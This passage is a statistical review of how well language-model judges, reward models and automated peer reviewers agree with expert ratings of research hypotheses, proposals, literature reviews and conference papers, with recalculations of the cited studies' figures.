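Each author received five hypotheses, chosen to differ in meaning, with at least two from reasoning models and two from other models. Authors scored each from 1 to 9 on four questions:

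- how novel it was, given the background;
- how feasible it would be to test;
- how probable it was that the hypothesis was true;
- how likely they would be to study it for a new paper.

Of the 112,101 scientists invited, 6,749 (6%) took part. Some dropped out early, and the survey ended early for anyone who failed a short test of the rating criteria. Bao and colleagues then excluded authors who didn't remember their paper well, rejected the extracted summary of it, or only partly consented to the use of their data. That left 25,139 rating sets from 5,259 people. Respondents resembled non-respondents in age, publications, citations and past use of AI in their research. They may still have differed in ways the researchers couldn't observe, such as patience with AI-generated ideas.

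### What the judges scored

Three judges rated the same hypotheses with the same definitions and scale: Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1, and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, which searches the web before answering. No judge's correlation with the scientists exceeded 0.35 on novelty, feasibility or probability. At 0.35, a judge's scores account for about 12% of the variance in the scientists' scores. Bao and colleagues didn't ask the judges to predict which ideas the authors would study.

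Deep Research did best of the three judges, and probability was the easiest quality to judge. The researchers also gave each judge a persona by adding the author's hypotheses to the prompt as a summary of their perspective. This helped a little in most settings, but it didn't significantly help Deep Research overall and made its novelty scores worse.

All three judges scored most ideas in the upper middle of the scale, while scientists often gave very high or very low scores. Telling the judges to give clearly poor ideas a 1 and clearly excellent ideas a 9 increased the standard deviation of their scores by only 0.33 points.

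For a second test, Bao and colleagues turned the scientists' ratings into 5,000 held-out pairs of hypotheses. Both hypotheses in a pair came from the same scientist's set of five, and they dropped pairs that the scientist had scored equally. They got each judge's choice either by comparing the scores it gave the two hypotheses separately or by asking it directly which was better.

| Judge | Feasibility: from scores / direct choice | Probability: from scores / direct choice | Novelty: from scores / direct choice |
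| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini Deep Research | 41% / 59% | 55% / 61% | 43% / 61% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 40% / 56% | 48% / 60% | 41% / 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36% / 58% | 43% / 60% | 30% / 53% |

Other automated measures did no better. Three leading reward models were right on 47% to 55% of pairs. Several common measures of novelty were also near chance, including the share of new word sequences, the distance in meaning from the background, and perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Perplexity scores from four models correlated at 0.84 to 0.94 with one another, but hardly at all with the scientists' novelty ratings.

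### Why the pair results look worse than the correlation

By the conversion given earlier, a correlation of 0.35 should put about 61% of random pairs in the right order, but Gemini 2.5 Flash ordered only 30% correctly on novelty, well below the 50% expected by chance.

The treatment of ties probably explains most of the below-chance results. The study counted a prediction as correct if its direction matched the scientist's preference. A judge that gives both hypotheses a 7 has predicted no direction, so it apparently gets the pair wrong. Bao and colleagues attribute the results to judges giving both hypotheses similar or neutral scores.

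Suppose a judge ties on 40 of 100 pairs and correctly orders 36 of the other 60. It is right on 60% of the pairs it doesn't tie, but its measured accuracy is 36% because ties count as errors. Breaking the ties at random would raise that to 56% on average. By the same arithmetic, Gemini 2.5 Flash must have tied on at least 40% of the novelty pairs, unless it did worse than chance on the rest.

Direct choice prevents ties because the judge has to pick one hypothesis. Deep Research then scored 59% to 61%, close to what a correlation of 0.35 implies. Swapping the two hypotheses or rewording the question changed the judges' answers considerably, but the results are still a better guide than separate scores to what the judges could tell apart. A developer who needs a ranking and has only tied scores could at least report the ties separately.

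Comparing ideas within one scientist's set is also a different task from predicting ratings across the whole dataset. The overall correlation partly reflects differences between papers and fields. Social scientists, for instance, gave ideas lower ratings than other scientists did on all three qualities. If a judge also scores social science ideas lower, its overall correlation rises, but it gets no better at choosing among five ideas about the same puzzle. Differences in strictness between scientists lower the overall correlation, because the judge has no information about which scientists are strict, but they cancel out when two ideas rated by the same scientist are compared.

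The hypotheses in each pair may also have been unusually close in rating. Bao and colleagues kept only consecutive pairs from each scientist's five hypotheses (first and second, second and third, and so on) because the others followed by transitivity. That reasoning works only if the five were numbered in order of rating, which would make every test pair neighbours in the ranking. Under the same normal model as before, a judge with a correlation of 0.35 would order such neighbours correctly only about 56% of the time, or slightly more with ties removed. If the hypotheses were instead numbered in the order they appeared, the pairs would not necessarily be neighbours in the ranking.

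### The 61% agreement between reviewers

To see what accuracy is realistic when human ratings are noisy, Bao and colleagues used peer reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences held between 2017 and 2025. They paired papers from the same conference, ranked each pair using the score from one reviewer of each paper, then ranked it again using the score from a different reviewer of each. The two rankings matched for 61.0% of pairs.

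The first reviewer of one paper is usually a different person from the first reviewer of the other, so differences in strictness add noise to both orderings. Two people who each read both papers would probably agree more often. Bao and colleagues acknowledge this and describe 61% as a minimum that a reliable model should exceed.

The researchers conclude that existing automated evaluators fall short of the human benchmark. That holds for the results from separate scores, but when Deep Research chose between ideas directly, it reached 61% on both novelty and probability, matching the benchmark. The best judge therefore matches human reviewers or falls far short of them depending on how the researchers asked for its verdict.

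The benchmark also comes from a very different task. The conference reviewers read whole papers by other people and gave overall scores. The preprint authors read hypotheses of one to three sentences about their own research and rated one quality at a time. Most of the conferences are also in computer science, which dominates the preprint site that Bao and colleagues excluded.

A judge could score higher than 61%. Agreement of 61% between two reviewers corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34, which puts the noise ceiling at √0.34 = 0.58. A flawless judge would therefore agree with a single reviewer on about 70% of pairs.

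### Learning the scientists' taste

Bao and colleagues next trained a reward model on the scientists' preferences, starting from Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open-weight model. It reads one hypothesis at a time and gives it separate scores for novelty, feasibility and probability. Training adjusts the model to reduce this loss on each pair:

loss = −log σ(Δ − λm)

Δ is the model's score for the hypothesis that the scientist preferred, minus its score for the other. The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and the loss is small when Δ is large. m is the gap between the scientist's two ratings, and λ sets how much that gap matters. When λ is above 0, the model's scores must differ more for two hypotheses rated 2 and 8 than for two rated 5 and 6.

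The model trained on every possible pair from each scientist got nearly 90% of its training pairs right but fewer than 60% of the test pairs. Training only on consecutive pairs reduced this overfitting. The researchers trained one general model on all the fields and one specialised model for each field.

| Field | Novelty: specialised / general | Feasibility: specialised / general | Probability: specialised / general |
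| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology | 69% / 63% | 62% / 57% | 67% / 64% |
| Chemistry | 60% / 63% | 48% / 59% | 62% / 68% |
| Medicine | 67% / 62% | 60% / 66% | 66% / 68% |
| Social science | 64% / 63% | 62% / 62% | 67% / 64% |

Bao and colleagues give the most prominence to the biology model, which has the most impressive results. They suggest that specialised models do better when a field has plenty of data, which would explain the poor results in chemistry. This explanation is less convincing for medicine, which supplied more than twice as many preprints as the social sciences but gained less from specialisation.

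The models' advantage over Deep Research, an existing judge, is also smaller than the average gain of 14 percentage points that the paper reports over the strongest baselines. The biology model beats Deep Research's direct choices by 8 points on novelty, 3 on feasibility and 6 on probability. In biology, the general model is within about 3 points of Deep Research on every quality, and slightly worse on feasibility. These comparisons are rough because Deep Research's figures cover all the fields together.

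The reward model's prompt also included the scientist's own hypotheses, while the prompt for direct choice contained only the background and the two candidates. The scientists' ratings depended strongly on how similar an idea was to their own, so the reward model may have learned to measure that similarity. Bao and colleagues don't report how well that similarity alone would predict which candidate a scientist rated higher, which would be the obvious baseline.

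Still, the results are good evidence that models can learn some expert taste. The general model beat chance on all three qualities in all four fields, with ratings from only a few thousand people. It also learned more than a single notion of a good idea. In medicine, a version trained only on novelty ordered 41% of feasibility pairs correctly, so it tended to rank ideas higher when scientists considered them harder to test. The qualities weren't fully independent, though, since a version trained only on probability ordered 62% of novelty pairs correctly in biology.

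### How far to trust the scientists' ratings

The scientists knew their own subjects well, which makes them a better human reference than crowd workers, but they were rating ideas that competed with, extended or repeated their own. Based on the study's coefficients, an idea with a similarity score 0.2 higher to a scientist's own hypotheses would be rated about 0.7 points higher on probability and 0.6 points lower on novelty.

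Some of this may reflect knowledge rather than bias. An author has usually tested the paper's hypothesis and knows the result, so an idea close to a confirmed hypothesis is more likely to be true. It is also less new to that author. A model judge sees only the background and the puzzle and isn't given the result, so some of its disagreement with the author will come from missing information rather than poor judgment.

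The scientists' preferences showed more clearly in what they wanted to study. Among ideas they rated equally on the three qualities, they were more willing to pursue those that resembled their own. An idea's probability also affected their willingness more than twice as much as its novelty did. Highly cited scientists were slightly less willing to adopt the ideas, although they rated the ideas' quality about the same as other scientists did. A judge trained to predict adoption would learn these tendencies, including the preference for safe projects.

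Participants were told that the hypotheses came from AI and that some might be intentionally weak. Some recipients replied with hostile messages, and others with praise. These attitudes probably had little effect on how any one scientist ranked the ideas, since all of them came from AI. But they may have shifted all of that scientist's scores up or down, which would lower a model judge's correlation with the human scores across the whole dataset.

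The biggest gap in the data is that only one scientist rated each idea, so the noise ceiling is unknown, as it was for the Arena votes. If the reliability were 0.34, as the conversion implies for conference reviewers, a measured correlation of 0.35 would mean that the judge's scores correlated at 0.60 with the stable quality of the ideas. If the reliability were 0.60, that correlation would be 0.45. Having two experts rate even a few hundred of the ideas would have narrowed this range.

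A rating is still a prediction about research that nobody has done. Scientists rate ideas because carrying out every one would take far too much time and money, as *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) points out. High agreement with the scientists would therefore show that a model judge matches their expectations, but not that it can pick the ideas that will work.

### Newer judges

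The three judges in the Bao study date from 2025, and much stronger models are now available. Two smaller studies with newer judges gave conflicting results on whether the problem persists.

*Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) gives a more encouraging result. Two annotators compared research proposals written by a model with reference proposals. GPT-5.1 agreed with them on 72% of verdicts about originality, and SciJudge-30B, which judges likely citation impact, agreed on 77%. Both figures exclude ties, and each is based on about 60 verdicts, so the margin of error is more than 10 points either way. If the annotators and the judge each favoured the reference proposal 80% of the time, they would agree 68% of the time by chance.

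In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026), human experts favoured research questions taken from real papers, while the model judges, which included Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, rated GPT-5.5's questions higher for novelty. The comparison used the best of five GPT-5.5 questions, which may have helped GPT-5.5. If the best question was the one the judge itself scored highest, it would beat the human question five times out of six by chance, even if all six questions were equally good.

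The experts often complained that the model's questions were narrow, like small tweaks to the background paper. Yet the human questions were closer to the background in wording and meaning, according to an automated measure of similarity. A question can evidently stay close to a paper's subject and still open a broader line of research, but neither the judges' ratings nor the similarity scores reflected this strength in the human questions.

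## Proposals, reports and literature reviews judged by small expert panels

Unlike Bao and colleagues' study, four smaller studies had several experts judge the same work, so the model judge's agreement with experts can be compared with the experts' agreement with each other. In most of these studies, the experts agreed only slightly more than expected by chance, and a model judge can match agreement that low without being a good judge.

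### Ten pairs of research reports

Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, describe a method for finding research ideas that existing researchers are unlikely to propose. They took 40 ideas from their method, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and random combinations of concepts. An AI agent ran small experiments on each idea and finished reports on 38 of them. GPT-5.5 then compared the reports in pairs.

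To check GPT-5.5, the researchers recruited 50 people online with graduate degrees and a background in computer science or AI. Each person compared one of ten pairs of reports, with five people assigned to each pair. GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts on 68% of votes (95% interval, 54% to 80%), while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. These figures are comparable because both measure agreement with one other person.

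As on MT-Bench, a judge can beat an expert here because each expert's vote is noisy. Suppose each expert picks the report that most experts would prefer with probability q, independently of the others. Two experts agree when both pick it or both miss it:

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.58, which gives q = 0.70

A judge that always picked the generally preferred report would therefore agree with a single expert 70% of the time.

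If the judge picks the preferred report with probability s, it agrees with one expert at a rate of

s × q + (1 − s) × (1 − q)

An agreement rate of 68% implies that GPT-5.5 would side with the consensus 95% of the time (s = 0.95). The bottom of the interval, 54%, implies that it would do so only 60% of the time (s = 0.60), less often than a single expert. Ten pairs are too few to distinguish between these rates. GPT-5.5 matched the majority on 8 of the 10 pairs, but random guessing would do at least that well 5.5% of the time. Reducing the margin of error from 13 points to 5 would take nearly 70 pairs, with five experts judging each.

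Other studies find the same pattern with more data. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) used a sample of 288 for its human check. People agreed with each other on which of two arguments was more persuasive 56% of the time, while the model judge agreed with the majority 72% of the time. A majority is easier to agree with than one person, but when the judge and a single person were each compared with everyone else, the judge did at least as well in 84% of comparisons. Across the text-labelling studies in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, comparing models with the coders' majority vote instead of with individual coders raised agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) by an average of 0.08.

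When experts disagree this much, a model can easily match their level of agreement. *Beyond correlation* (2024) demonstrates this with a random labeller. If two people label an item differently, their agreement on it is already zero, so a random label can't agree with them any less. Random labels can therefore look as good as human ones on a dataset with enough disputed items. On items where people nearly all agreed, human–human agreement was much higher than human–model agreement.

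The natural check is to look at the report pairs on which the experts were unanimous. Artiles and colleagues don't list the votes, but their totals fit only two patterns:

| Pairs split 5–0 | Pairs split 4–1 | Pairs split 3–2 | Highest agreement any judge could reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0 | 7 | 72% |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 76% |

In both patterns, GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts on every pair where they were unanimous. There were at most three such pairs, so the evidence is encouraging but very limited.

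The researchers also had GPT-5.5 compare ideas before any experiments, asking which was more original while still making sense, a task the expert check didn't cover. Ten human raters had given Claude's ideas and the new method's ideas the same average quality, 4.03 out of 5. GPT-5.5 chose Claude's ideas in 49% of their matches, but in only 28% after the weaker half of each source's ideas was dropped. Perhaps Claude's ideas were good but unoriginal, or GPT-5.5 judged originality differently from people. The human raters gave Claude's ideas 3.8 for novelty and the new method's 3.9.

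### Three judges of the same research plans

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained Qwen3-30B to write research plans, using a model judge's scores as the reward. For the final evaluation, 25 machine learning experts compared plans the model wrote before and after training. Three experts compared the plans for each of 100 research goals, and the researchers allotted 45 minutes to each comparison. The experts preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time.

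Three model judges made the same comparisons, with very different results. The last column covers a larger test set of 685 goals.

| Judge | Agreement with expert majority | Kappa | How often it preferred the trained model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-Thinking | 75.3% | 0.44 | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% | 0.27 | 80% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 50.0% | 0.08 | 52% |
| Majority of the three | 69.2% | 0.30 | not given |

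A developer using only Claude as the judge would have concluded that training hardly helped, while one using only Gemini would have seen a huge improvement. The judges' majority vote agreed with the experts less than GPT-5-Thinking did alone.

The percentages make Gemini look almost as good as GPT-5-Thinking, but the kappas don't. Working back from the kappas and the last column, the expert majority preferred the trained model's plan on about 74% of the goals. Always choosing that plan would have roughly matched Gemini's percent agreement, with a kappa of 0. (The margins on the kappas are around 0.2, so GPT-5-Thinking's lead over Gemini is uncertain, though its lead over Claude is fairly clear.)

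Goel and colleagues also report that when all three experts agreed, they favored the trained model 31 to 2. If every expert had chosen the trained model's plan with a 70% probability, whatever the goal, they would have been unanimous on about 37 goals, split 34 to 3. The unanimous verdicts therefore support a general preference for the trained model, but provide little evidence about whether experts agreed on which particular plans were worse. Tied scores would reduce the expected number of unanimous verdicts, so the experts may have agreed somewhat more than this calculation suggests. GPT-5-Thinking's kappa also suggests some real agreement among them, because no judge can be expected to score above 0 against votes that are pure noise.

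Percent agreement can also mislead when criteria are compared. GPT-5-Thinking agreed with the experts 84% of the time on which plan better met the stated requirements and 66% of the time on which was clearer to carry out, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.33 on both. Experts favored the trained model 77% of the time on requirements and 44% on clarity. Agreement by chance is more likely when preferences are lopsided, which is enough to explain the difference in percent agreement. Goel and colleagues attribute such gaps to some criteria being more objective than others.

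The judges and experts disagreed most about individual rubric items. Each goal came with ten requirements that a language model had extracted from a published paper, such as "the framework must be fully automated". The judges agreed with 89% to 98% of the experts' decisions that a plan failed an item, but with only 22% to 49% of their decisions that a plan satisfied one. Specificity was therefore high and sensitivity very low, with a Youden's J between 0.20 and 0.40. GPT-5-Thinking was the best judge of overall preference but the worst judge of rubric items, where its kappa was 0.10.

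The experts may have been too lenient, since they usually passed an item if the plan addressed it even imperfectly. Goel and colleagues think the model judges treated partial answers more strictly. Each judge was also stricter with one model than with the other. Among the items that experts considered satisfied, GPT-5-Thinking passed 29% for the trained model and 22% for the original, while Gemini passed 46% and 49%. Experts put the trained model about 6 points ahead on items satisfied. With these error rates, GPT-5-Thinking would put it about 8 points ahead and Gemini would show almost no difference, although Gemini favored the trained model more than any other judge did in direct comparisons.

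### Human and machine literature reviews

Models wrote all the reports and plans in those two studies, but Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) also included human writing in *LitReview Arena*. They recruited 105 people who had written AI papers and matched them to topics they knew. These experts compared anonymous literature reviews from nine AI systems and from human authors, and gave about 3,000 judgments, each covering five criteria.

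Experts ranked the human drafts first on every criterion. On overall usefulness, AI systems won 208 of 904 decisive matches against them, or 23%. Qwen3-235B then judged a sample of 500 comparisons and ranked the human drafts eighth out of ten on every criterion. It put GPT-5.2's reviews first. Its ratings imply that a human draft would almost never beat a GPT-5.2 review, while the experts' ratings imply that the human draft would win about 78% of the time.

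Zhao and colleagues report that the judge did moderately well on literature coverage, where its ranking of the ten sources correlated at 0.552 with the experts' ranking, and worse on criteria that require synthesis. Their published ratings suggest a different explanation for this gap. The last column below shows the correlation recalculated for the nine AI systems alone.

| Criterion | Judge–expert accuracy on single comparisons | Expert–expert agreement | Correlation of rankings, as reported | Correlation without human drafts |
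| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Literature coverage | 59% | 83% | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Support for claims | 55% | 56% | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| Structure | 60% | 64% | 0.47 | 0.98 |
| Research suggestions | 62% | 56% | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Overall usefulness | 61% | 86% | 0.47 | 0.97 |

Without the human drafts, the judge ranked the systems almost exactly as the experts did on structure, suggestions and overall usefulness, and coverage was its weakest criterion. So the low correlations come mostly from one very large error. (With the human drafts included, the published ratings give 0.64 for overall usefulness, not the reported 0.47. Zhao and colleagues may have used only the 500 sampled comparisons for the reported figure.)

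The individual comparisons don't support a simple split between coverage and synthesis either. The judge's accuracy was furthest below expert–expert agreement on coverage and overall usefulness, and slightly above it on research suggestions. The five expert–expert figures are uncertain, because all are multiples of 1/36 and so may come from as few as 36 comparisons. The judge also gets half credit whenever an expert called a tie or rejected both drafts, which pulls its accuracy towards 50%.

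Zhao and colleagues suspect that the judge rated human drafts so badly because it mistook fluent, model-like writing for quality. A second judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, agreed with Qwen3-235B on 74% to 78% of verdicts, so the preference may be shared. The experts also had more information, since they could follow the citations and search for missing papers, while the judge was given only the two texts. That could explain the errors about coverage and claims, but it explains the errors about structure less well. Judges in the novelty study described earlier erred in the same direction, preferring GPT-5.5's research questions to questions from real papers.

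Newer judges agreed more closely with the experts. GPT-5.4's overall ranking correlated with theirs at 0.77, which is possible only if it placed the human drafts sixth or higher. Its correlation was higher on research suggestions (0.77) than on coverage (0.67), the reverse of the order that Zhao and colleagues emphasize, and only 0.37 on support for claims. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.81 overall and at least 0.61 on every criterion.

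Showing the judge examples of expert verdicts also helped. Qwen3-235B's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with randomly chosen examples, and to 0.79 with research suggestions from human drafts and examples chosen for similar structure or topic. Part of the gain could come from the judge learning that experts prefer the human-written draft, because correcting that one placement would fix most of the ranking. Scores for the nine AI systems alone would show whether it had learned anything else.

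### Student proposals and the single-reviewer baseline

Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Better Ideas*, collected 70 one-page research proposals, a first version and a revision from each of 35 student teams. Some teams worked with AI and others only with people. Human reviewers and four model judges scored every proposal from 1 to 5 and ranked the proposals that addressed the same question.

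Averaged across all ratings, the human reviewers gave the AI-assisted proposals and the others the same score, 3.605. GPT-4.1 scored the AI-assisted proposals 0.13 points higher, with an interval of 0.01 to 0.25. The largest difference was on how broadly an idea would apply, where GPT-4.1 scored the AI-assisted proposals 0.35 points higher and the reviewers scored them 0.16 points lower. This is suggestive evidence of bias, but much weaker than the reversal in the literature reviews. Both kinds of team worked on the same question in only one of 20 cases, so GPT-4.1's higher scores may reflect the questions rather than the AI assistance. GPT-4.1's score difference was also not quite statistically distinguishable from the reviewers' (p = 0.059).

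Chen and colleagues compare each model judge with the human panel's average and use a single reviewer's agreement with that average as the human baseline.

| Rater | Correlation with panel scores | Average error in points | Kendall's tau with panel ranking | Pairs in the panel's order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single human reviewer | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 83.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 80.5% |
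| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 71.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.39 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 67.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 59.8% |

Which judge is best depends on the measure. Claude had the highest correlation with the panel's scores but the largest error, because it scored proposals 0.83 points too low on average. Qwen's error was about the same as a human reviewer's, yet its rankings had almost no relation to the panel's. This is possible because a judge can keep its average error small by giving every proposal a typical score. Qwen found the panel's favorite on 30% of questions, about as often as guessing would with three or four proposals per question.

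The judges came closest to human agreement on detail and clarity, and most were further from it on novelty and feasibility. Chen and colleagues conclude that a clear gap remains between the judges and human reviewers, especially in rankings.

That conclusion depends on a baseline that is probably too generous to the humans. The panel average apparently includes the score of the reviewer being tested, so each reviewer is partly being compared with himself or herself. If k reviewers score each proposal and any two of them correlate at r, then one reviewer's correlation with the full average is

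√((1 + (k − 1) × r) / k)

With three reviewers whose scores are uncorrelated (r = 0), this is √(1/3) = 0.58, which matches the reported baseline. With five reviewers, a baseline of 0.58 implies that two reviewers correlate at only 0.17, and that one reviewer would correlate at about 0.28 with the average of the other four. GPT-4.1's 0.42 would then be higher than a typical reviewer's agreement with colleagues. Chen and colleagues could settle this with their existing ratings by leaving each reviewer's own score out of the average.

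## Automated peer review of papers

Conference peer review offers far more human judgments than any panel recruited for a study. ICLR, a major machine learning conference, publishes its reviews, scores and decisions, so a developer can test a model judge on thousands of papers without paying experts. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) used this data in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* to test the Automated Reviewer, a judge they built for the AI Scientist. The AI Scientist is a system that comes up with research ideas, runs the experiments and writes the papers.

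### How the Automated Reviewer works

OpenAI's o4-mini reads a paper's text and the reviewer guidelines of NeurIPS, another major machine learning conference. It lists strengths and weaknesses, scores the paper on soundness, presentation, contribution and overall quality, and recommends acceptance or rejection. It does this five times with the same prompt. The model then takes the role of an area chair, the person who weighs a paper's reviews, and merges the five into a meta-review with a final decision. It doesn't search the literature, so its assessment of novelty depends on what it learned in training.

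Repeated runs seemed to help, though they can't remove the model's biases. In Yamada and colleagues' development tests, balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) rose from 72% with one review to 77% with five, although the margins of error were about 11 points. The final version scored 69% in the main validation. Some of that drop probably comes from selection, because the best of many variants tested on a small sample usually looks better than it is.

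### Two committees reviewing the same papers

The human baseline comes from a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which the organizers sent about 10% of submissions to two committees. Each committee had its own reviewers and area chairs, and neither knew about the duplication. Yamada and colleagues treated one committee's decisions as the truth and measured how well the other committee matched them.

In the 2021 experiment, both committees accepted 99 papers and both rejected 462, but they disagreed on 203. Of the 206 papers that the first committee accepted, the second rejected 107, or 52%. A NeurIPS presentation on this experiment and a similar one from 2014 refers to "little correlation between independent committees". That somewhat understates the agreement in 2021. If each committee accepted papers above a cutoff on a normally distributed score, the counts imply that the two sets of scores correlated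 at about 0.51.

Yamada and colleagues then compared the Automated Reviewer's decisions with ICLR's on 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024 and on a separate set from 2025. Sensitivity here is the share of accepted papers that the rater also accepted. The last three rows of the table follow from the published error rates.

| | Second NeurIPS committee | Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 | Automated Reviewer, 2025 |
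| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 69% | 66% |
| Percent agreement | 73% | 65% | 63% |
| F1 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Sensitivity | 48% | 83% | 83% |
| Specificity | 83% | 55% | 48% |
| Share of papers the conference accepted | 27% | 35% | 44% |
| Share of papers the rater accepted | 26% | 58% | 66% |
| F1 from accepting every paper | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.61 |

### Is the comparison like for like?

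The Automated Reviewer's F1 score isn't directly comparable with the human committee's. F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision, where precision is the share of the rater's accepted papers that the conference also accepted. Precision rises with the share of accepted papers in the test set, which was higher in the ICLR sets than at NeurIPS. A judge that accepted every paper in the 2025 ICLR set would get an F1 of 0.61, well above the human committee's 0.49 on its own set. If the Automated Reviewer kept its error rates but 27% of the papers were accepted, as at NeurIPS, its F1 would be 0.54 using the earlier error rates and 0.51 using those from 2025, and most of its lead over the committee would disappear.

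On the earlier papers, the Automated Reviewer agreed with ICLR's decisions no more often than if it had rejected every paper. Comparing balanced accuracy is more convincing because it doesn't depend on the share of accepted papers. On the 2025 papers, the Automated Reviewer and the human committee have the same Youden's J (a rescaled balanced accuracy), 0.31, although the committee rejected most papers and the Automated Reviewer accepted most of them.

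This leniency depends heavily on the model and prompt. In the development tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted about 82% of papers and GPT-4o about 6%, as inferred from their error rates. When Yamada and colleagues told o4-mini to reject a paper if uncertain, its specificity rose to 82%, almost the same as the human committee's, and its sensitivity was 59%, compared with the committee's 48%. They didn't adopt this version, although it comes closest to comparing the judge and the committee at equal strictness. The margins of error are about 10 points, so the result is weak evidence that the judge was better.

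Other differences between the two tests probably favor the humans. The ICLR set for 2025 has an acceptance rate of 44%, while the conference's actual rate was 32%, perhaps because the set leaves out withdrawn papers. Authors often withdraw after bad reviews, so the missing papers would mostly be easy rejections. The human baseline also comes from whole committees, with several reviewers and an area chair per paper. Yamada and colleagues say the Automated Reviewer has a higher F1 than the average human reviewer, but their experiment did not test individual reviewers.

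They acknowledge that the papers came from different conferences but argue that no better comparison was possible, because ICLR is the only major conference in the field that publishes all its decisions and NeurIPS 2021 is the only modern experiment of this kind.

Noise in committee decisions also limits how accurate any judge can appear. Under the same normal model, a judge that perfectly predicted each paper's average rating across committees would reach a balanced accuracy of only about 75% against one committee's decisions. If ICLR's decisions are about as noisy as those at NeurIPS, a score of 66% is therefore only about 9 points below the maximum.

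### Could the judge have seen the decisions?

Papers from 2017 to 2024, and their public reviews and decisions, may have been in o4-mini's training data. The 2025 papers came after its training cutoff, so the drop in balanced accuracy from 69% to 66% could be because the model hadn't already seen the decisions. Given the margins of error, the true drop could be anywhere from zero to about 8 points. Yamada and colleagues conclude that any contamination had a minimal effect, but this comparison can't establish that. Whether or not they are right, the model's balanced accuracy on the 2025 papers alone matches the human baseline.

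A PDF can also reveal the decision directly. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, removed such information before showing papers to their judges. Yamada and colleagues don't mention this step when they describe their test. If their PDFs did show the decision, the Automated Reviewer can't have relied on it much, because its balanced accuracy would then have been far above 69%.

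### A score that matches one reviewer

Another widely used judge, usually called the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, predicts reviewers' scores instead of decisions. Jiang and Ng describe it in *Get detailed AI feedback on your research paper (free!)*. They built it so that researchers could get comments without waiting months for a conference's reviews. It searches arXiv for related work, summarizes the most relevant papers, and writes a review based on the submission and those summaries.

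The system rates each paper on seven dimensions, including originality, soundness of experiments and clarity. Jiang and Ng fitted a linear regression to human scores for 150 ICLR 2025 submissions to combine the seven ratings into one score, then tested it on another 147. Its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.42 with those of one human reviewer, compared with 0.41 between two human reviewers. Jiang and Ng conclude that the system is approaching human-level performance.

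The score's estimated correlation with the reviewers' shared view of a paper, meaning the average that a very large group of them would reach, is 0.42/√0.41 = 0.66 by the noise-ceiling formula. The same formula gives √0.41 = 0.64 for a single human reviewer. The system seems to track the shared view about as well as one reviewer does, but less well than the average of two reviewers, which would correlate with that view at 0.76.

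The 0.66 estimate is uncertain by more than 0.2 in either direction, because with 147 papers the 95% interval for the 0.42 is about 0.28 to 0.55. The formula also treats reviewers as interchangeable and assumes that their errors are independent of one another and of the judge's. There are good reasons to doubt that the errors are independent.

ICLR reviewers can read each other's reviews and change their scores, which may have raised their correlation above what independent reviewers would reach. Results from the NeurIPS committees, which had no contact with each other, suggest that it did. If three reviewers scored each paper, a correlation of 0.51 between committees implies a reliability of only about 0.25 for one reviewer, though this may be too low because area chairs also add noise. With a reliability of 0.25, the same 0.42 would imply a correlation of 0.84 with the view that independent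 reviewers share.

AI assistance would bias the estimate in the other direction. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of ICLR reviews which found that at least 15.8% were written with AI assistance. If reviewers take scores or criticisms from a language model, the judge will correlate with them partly because it shares that model's biases, and the 0.42 will be too high.

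Leakage is harder to assess for this system than for the Automated Reviewer. Jiang and Ng don't name the language model behind it, so readers can't compare its training cutoff with the ICLR 2025 dates. They also don't mention limiting the literature search to work that predates each paper's submission.

Predicting acceptance was harder for the system than matching a score. Jiang and Ng report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random accepted paper scores higher than a random rejected one, with ties counting half. It was 0.75 for the system and 0.84 for one human reviewer. As they point out, the human score had an unfair advantage because it was one of the scores on which the conference based its decision. (Yamada and colleagues report AUCs of 0.69 and 0.65 for the Automated Reviewer, but these equal its balanced accuracy to within rounding. They probably use only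 its accept or reject verdicts, so they aren't comparable with the 0.75.)

*ScholarPeer* (Goyal, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 automated reviewers on 1,786 ICLR papers from 2020 to 2025. Their scores had correlations of 0.28 to 0.43 with human rankings, and the paper's own system had the highest. Versions of the AI Scientist's reviewer with newer models got 0.33 to 0.39. The 0.43 may be a weaker result than the Stanford system's 0.42, because the human ranking may average several reviewers' scores. If it averages four reviewers, each with a reliability of 0.41, then 0.43 implies a correlation of only 0.50 with their shared view. Many of the papers are also old enough that the models may have seen their reviews in training.

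### Lenient scores and the middle of the scale

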